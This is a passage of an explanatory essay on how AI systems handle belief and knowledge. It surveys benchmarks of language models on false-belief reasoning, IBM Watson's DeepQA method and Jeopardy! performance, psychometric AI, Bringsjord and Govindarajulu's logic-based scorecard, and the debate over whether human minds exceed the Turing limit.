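Language models may have a different solution. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) traces a model's separation of belief from reality to how it routes information through an internal slot that the two share. Beliefs about beliefs reuse the slot. If this is right, the models have learned, without being programmed to, something that performs part of an operator's function. Tests are needed to show whether it does so reliably.

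### How language models handle belief

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of whether models distinguish knowledge from belief. The team wrote 13,000 questions in 13 formats, using true and false statements from ten subject areas, and eventually tested 24 models. In one format, the user tells the model "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and then asks "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. In other formats, the question is about what someone called James or Mary believes.

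A journal version followed in November 2025. Nature Asia's press release about it, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives the main results. "Newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
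| Drop when the user's own belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop when someone else's belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The drops compare how often the models acknowledged false beliefs and true ones. The last two rows differ strikingly. If the newer models couldn't separate belief from fact, they should have had trouble with Mary's false beliefs as well as the user's, but they had almost none with Mary's. The researchers found that models tended to correct the user instead of answering the question, so the problem may come more from how developers train models to respond to misinformation than from any missing logic.

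In the group's calculus, if James knows that Mary knows that it is raining, then James knows that it is raining, because what Mary knows is true and James knows whatever follows from his knowledge. For their questions about nested knowledge like this, Suzgun and colleagues accept "undeterminable" as well as "yes", which is more realistic because James might not draw the inference. None of their question formats involves two names for one person, so the test doesn't cover the detective's problem.

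Stories are harder than single sentences because the reader has to work out who believes what. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, reviews earlier work in which models showed some sensitivity to characters' beliefs but often failed after small changes to the story. We would expect this pattern if the models had memorized the famous examples.

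*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that models which reason before answering handle altered stories better. Their output sometimes identifies the task as a classic false-belief test, but recognising the test can't fully explain the improvement, since the models also improved on other kinds of task. Claude often worked through each character's point of view unprompted. Still, both Claude and GPT-5 scored zero on some of the altered tasks.

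Even a very short story can involve several layers of belief. The benchmark *OmniToM* (2026) separates the facts a story narrates from what each character believes. In one story, Emma keeps coughing, and her father says she must have a frog in her throat. A good reader will note that her father doesn't literally believe this, and that Emma knows he doesn't.

Another experiment required models to act on their understanding. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), a model had to give a character a particular belief by moving objects between rooms and directing characters around. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, reports that six models and a group of people attempted 600 tasks. GPT-5 solved about 80% and was the only model to beat the human participants. When the target belief was false, its success rate was about 25 percentage points above theirs,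 while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was about 21 points below. It is hard to give a character a false belief without distinguishing what is true from what the character thinks is true. But GPT-5 was less robust than people when the context changed.

Slightly newer models show the same unevenness. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results on a benchmark that asks about the same belief in several ways. On its strictest score, which requires a model to answer every version correctly, GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and people scored 87.5. People did almost equally well on every version, but the models often got one right and another wrong, even though both required the same reasoning. A program that stored each belief as an explicit formula and derived all its answers from that formula should not have this problem if it read the story correctly.

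## Watson, psychometric AI and the authors' later claims about general intelligence

In February 2011, nearly eight months before Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's talk in Thessaloniki, American television showed IBM's Watson playing *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the quiz's most successful champions. In the quiz, the host reads a clue, contestants race to press a buzzer, and a wrong answer costs money. After two games, Watson had $77,147, Jennings had $24,000 and Rutter had $21,600.

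Watson had no Internet connection while it played, and instead searched its own store of about 200 million pages, which included the full text of Wikipedia. The abstract of *Given the Web, What is Intelligence, Really?* mentions only systems "on the Web", but a machine that searches a copy of Wikipedia is no more intelligent than one that searches the original. If the 2012 argument works against Web systems, it should also work against Watson, unless Watson did much more than find text.

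### From a clue to an answer

In May 1898, Portugal celebrated the 400th anniversary of an explorer's arrival in India, and the answer to one clue was that explorer's name. A person might subtract 400 from 1898 and remember that Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498. Watson used IBM's DeepQA method, which collects many possible answers and determines which has the best support. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu give a simplified account of DeepQA in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watson's DeepQA Architecture*.

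Watson first broke the clue into key words and phrases and searched for related text. It could produce around 100 candidate answers, which here might have included Magellan and Columbus as well as da Gama. It gathered around 100 pieces of evidence for each candidate. Suppose one stored page says that Portugal celebrated an anniversary of Magellan's voyage, and another says that da Gama landed in India in May 1498. The first page shares more words with the clue, so a program that counts matching words will favour Magellan, whereas one that compares dates will favour da Gama.

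Watson had up to 100 of these scoring programs. With 100 pieces of evidence for each candidate, they produced about 10,000 numbers per candidate and about a million for the whole clue. To turn a candidate's numbers into a single confidence score, Watson used logistic regression. It multiplied each number by a weight, added the results to get a total *s*, and converted the total to a value between 0 and 1:

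confidence = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>)

A total of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Training on questions with known answers determined how much weight each scoring program received. Watson evaluated the candidate answers in several rounds. The first round cut the list to the strongest candidates, and later rounds compared those with one another and used special weights for rare kinds of question, such as those about word origins.

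Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in its best answer was high enough. It could do so within about eight milliseconds of the signal that opened the buzzers, while the human players needed tenths of a second just to notice the light. Some of its winning margin therefore came from speed. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Artificial Intelligence* that Watson was also lucky. While the contest was still close, it happened to find a "Daily Double", a clue on which a player can bet, and won a decisive sum.

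The last clue of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city with one airport named after a Second World War hero and another named after a battle. Jennings and Rutter both answered Chicago. Watson answered Toronto, with 14% confidence, against 11% for Chicago. It lost only the $947 it had bet.

Another mistake is more relevant to the 2012 argument. Jennings wrongly answered a clue with "the '20s", and Watson then gave the same answer because it could not recognise what the other players said. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu note that a good bet in *Jeopardy!* may depend on a player's beliefs about the other players' states of mind, such as how nervous they are. They want an intensional logic for this kind of reasoning. Watson won without one, calculating its bets from its own confidence and a statistical model of the game.

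### Quiz shows and intelligence tests

Whether Watson's win showed intelligence depends on what we think intelligence tests measure. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2003), Bringsjord and Schimanski had proposed psychometric AI, named after psychometrics, the part of psychology that measures mental abilities. They first equate being intelligent with doing very well on every intelligence test that psychologists have validated. They then widen the range of tests. In their final definition, psychometric AI aims to build systems that do at least solidly on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability, including tests of mechanical skill and tests of creativity, such as one where the test-taker comes up with unusual uses for tin cans.

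A *Jeopardy!* win doesn't meet this definition, because the quiz is entertainment that psychologists haven't validated as a measure of mental ability. Even if they had, Watson would still have to succeed on all the other tests. Bringsjord and Schimanski trace this demand for breadth to Descartes's point that a machine may do well at some things but will fail at others. At most, Watson had made progress on general knowledge.

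The psychologist Douglas Detterman responded to Watson's win by offering to create, with colleagues, a new set of intelligence tests that would give the computer a real IQ score. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a program had done quite well on standard IQ tests in 2003, yet computers in general were still very stupid. A person who does well on an IQ test can usually do many other things well, but engineers can write a program that does nothing except take the test.

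A program could even pass a fixed test without reasoning, because the test has a finite number of questions and the program could store the right answer to each. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu make a similar point about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. A machine would pass if its stored pieces of text happened to fit the judge's questions. They argue that it would still fail Descartes's test, because that test requires the capacity to answer arbitrary questions.

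No examiner can ask every question, so examiners have to infer the capacity from a sample. The inference is safer if the examiner chooses the questions after the engineers have finished. *Jeopardy!* did something like this by having a third party pick clues at random from unaired episodes. The clues were new to Watson, but a quiz clue usually asks for a fact that somebody has written down, so a new clue does not always pose an unseen problem.

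Puzzles can be better tests. Bringsjord and Schimanski's robot PERI solved a puzzle with four coloured blocks, whose 24 faces all had different patterns. It had to fit the blocks together so that touching edges had the same colour. PERI inspected the blocks with a camera, worked out a solution and assembled it with a mechanical arm. It could solve the hardest arrangement in seconds, while a clever person might need several minutes to half an hour. The researchers had given it a general method for this kind of puzzle, so it didn't need stored solutions.

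PERI poses a problem for the 2012 argument. Bringsjord and Schimanski say that its method works for solid shapes whose features can be described "in extensional first-order fashion". Bringsjord's own laboratory had therefore built a machine that solved new problems without an intensional logic. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could object that PERI's builders supplied the method. But they also supply the rules that their theorem prover follows, so the objection would apply to their own systems too.

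In 2012, Bringsjord and John Licato took the idea further with the Piaget-MacGuyver Room, a proposed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. The room is named after the child psychologist Jean Piaget and a television hero who improvises his way out of trouble with whatever is at hand. The machine's engineers know in advance what the room contains, but not what the test will be. To count as generally intelligent, the machine must pass any test that can be made from the room's contents, so a method for solving one kind of block puzzle would not be enough.

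This is close to Descartes's standard, and the examiner still has to judge from a few trials. Knowing which kinds of question are harder would also help, a problem that Govindarajulu, Licato and Bringsjord took up in *Toward a Formalization of QA Problem Classes* (2014). The laboratory's later robot, PERI.2, appeared in *PERI.2 Goes to PreSchool and Beyond, in Search of AGI* (2022).

### Ranking Watson by its logic

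Bringsjord and Govindarajulu knew Watson well. IBM had given RPI a Watson system and paid for some of their work on it. David Ferrucci, who led IBM's Watson team, had written a book with Bringsjord about a storytelling program. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu presented their assessment of Watson at Oxford in September 2013 and developed it in a later chapter.

Bringsjord complained in 1998 that chess was too easy a challenge for AI. In their 2016 chapter, *Leibniz's Art of Infallibility, Watson, and the Philosophy, Theory, and Future of AI*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu grant that Watson was different because it had won an open-ended game based on natural language. They propose to assess AI systems with a "scorecard" based on the kinds of formal logic the systems use. Their inspiration is Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician, who wanted a universal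 logical language for systematic thought.

The logics differ in expressive power, which is the range of things they can state. These are some of the main ones in the Oxford slides, with examples added:

| Logic | What it can express | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | "And", "or", "not" and "if" between whole statements | If it rains, the match is off. |
| Description logics | Categories and relations, with limited uses of "all" and "some" | Every explorer is a person. |
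| First-order | "All" and "some" applied freely to objects | Some guard fears every prisoner who fears him. |
| Second-order | "All" and "some" applied to properties | Jekyll has every property that Hyde has. |
| Epistemic | Knowledge and belief | The detective knows that Hyde is guilty. |
| Temporal, epistemic and deontic | Time and obligation as well | The detective knows that she ought to arrest Hyde tomorrow. |
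| Infinitary | Infinitely long statements | The number is 0, or 1, or 2, and so on for ever. |

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's (2013) slides, *What Does Watson 2.0 Tell us About the Philosophy, Theory, & Future of AI?*, add "UIMA output" to this picture. UIMA is the software framework that Watson used to analyse text. The label comes after the description logics and fragments of first-order logic but before full first-order logic, which suggests that they rank Watson's output below first-order logic. Their own calculus belongs with the much richer logics of time, knowledge and obligation. The last slides also rank kinds of AI, from "canine" and "monkey" AI through "Full-Watson" AI to "Person-Aspiring AI".

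Watson's low place in the ranking means that it was limited in what it could state, but is little guide to how well it could play. Its answers were mostly names, and even a weak notation can express "Vasco da Gama". The ranking would matter more in a game where players had to explain who was bluffing whom. The logics are also less strictly ordered than the table suggests. A simple logic of knowledge can express "Anna knows that it is raining", which ordinary first-order logic has trouble with, but without "all" and "some" it can't express "Everyone has a mother".

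Zadrozny, de Paiva and Moss wanted more logic for a different reason. In *Explaining Watson Polymath Style*, they argued that Watson needed a formal semantics, a mathematical account of meaning, because systems like it had no theoretical foundation. They proposed that many researchers develop one together. Such an account could explain why Watson's methods worked without requiring Watson itself to reason in a logic.

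### Learning by reading

In their main entry on AI for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write that Watson can't converse on the fly. They add that neither Watson nor AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, could read the rules of Go in plain English and write a program to play it. Language models can now converse on the fly and write a Go program from the rules in plain English.

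The entry also describes reading as one of the great unsolved problems of AI. A machine needs vast knowledge, and it can't get that much unless it reads or listens. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu doubted that machine learning could help, because it learned functions from examples. Given the pairs 1 and 1, 2 and 4, and 3 and 9, for instance, a program might learn to square numbers. They thought that this approach could not model learning by reading, "at least for the foreseeable future".

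Language models are strong evidence against this. In their initial training, they learn to predict the next word or part of a word from a stretch of text. That is learning a function from examples, yet the trained models can answer questions about the content of those texts. The entry's signs of successful reading include answering test questions on a subject and justifying the answers. Models can often do both, though the justifications they write may not reflect how they reached the answers.

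Bringsjord and Govindarajulu would still ask for a justification. In *Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?*, a 2018 paper with two colleagues, they concluded that these machines do not learn. They also pursue justification in their own systems. A paper by Michael Giancola and Bringsjord, on the RAIR Lab's list for 2022, is about explaining proofs in modal logic, a family of intensional logics, in ordinary language. If the standard is an explicit argument that someone can check, the computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 come close to meeting it, at least in mathematics.

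### Minds and Turing machines

Near the end of the Oxford talk, Bringsjord returned to a much stronger claim from *Superminds*, his 2003 book with Michael Zenzen. According to the book, people can process information in ways that no ordinary computer can, even with unlimited time and memory. The boundary of what such a computer can do is called the Turing limit, after the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of computing. Bringsjord and Zenzen also argue that people have a kind of conscious experience that no machine can have.

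One of the slides gives an example from programming, with this formula:

∀*u* ∀*v* [∃*k* H(*n*, *k*, *u*, *v*) ↔ ∃*k*′ H(*m*, *k*′, *u*, *v*)]

H(*n*, *k*, *u*, *v*) means that program *n*, given input *u*, stops after *k* steps with output *v*. The formula means that programs *n* and *m* always give the same output for the same input, though one may take longer. No computer program can decide whether this is true for every pair of programs. However, programmers often rewrite a program and convince themselves that the new version does the same as the old one. In the encyclopedia notes, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call it "obvious" that people routinely solve problems from the Turing-unsolvable range, and they find further examples in introductory set theory.

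The examples don't support the conclusion. A problem is Turing-unsolvable if no single program can answer every question of that kind, but many individual questions may be easy. For example, a computer can verify that adding zero to a program's result changes nothing. To exceed the Turing limit, a person would need a method that works for every pair of programs. No programmer has one, which is partly why software has bugs.

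The 2012 argument doesn't depend on this claim, and in one respect it gives more reason for hope about machines. Engineers can give a machine an intensional logic if it needs one, and the group's theorem prover already runs on ordinary computers. But if people exceed the Turing limit, no logic that runs on an ordinary computer will be enough. A grant summary published by the Templeton Foundation describes two separate limits, one concerning infinitary reasoning, which it calls extensional, and another concerning the large number of intensional operators that human knowledge seems to need.

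Psychometric AI could succeed even if *Superminds* is right. Every test psychologists give has a finite number of questions, and an ordinary computer could in principle answer them all. Bringsjord has long accepted that machines might behave as if they had minds, but denied that they would really have them.

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport is more optimistic about AI than Bringsjord. The American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2018) carried an exchange between them, and they later planned a debate book in which Bringsjord would argue that AI won't succeed. In *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the opposing side, Rapaport (2022) treats AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable. Only a logical or mathematical argument, he says, could prove that some part of it isn't. Experts accept Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program,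 whether it will eventually stop, but no argument that part of the human mind is uncomputable has won similar agreement.

Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think AI won't succeed. This doesn't mean AI will succeed, since a task can be possible in principle but too hard in practice. But it puts the burden of proof on Bringsjord, and the programming example doesn't meet it.

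Rapaport also argues that what a computer does need not be a mere simulation. A program that composes in the style of Bach really does write music, even if the music is bad. A program could likewise really solve problems, which is all the 2012 paper's standard requires.

Bringsjord and Rapaport are closer on intensional logic. In their encyclopedia notes, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu cite SNePS as an AI system that tries to deal with problems that require intensional logics. SNePS, which Rapaport and Stuart Shapiro wrote about in 1999, reads stories and keeps fictional things apart from real ones. Rapaport lists consciousness, the felt quality of experience, and mathematical intuition as possible obstacles to AI, but not the need for an intensional logic.
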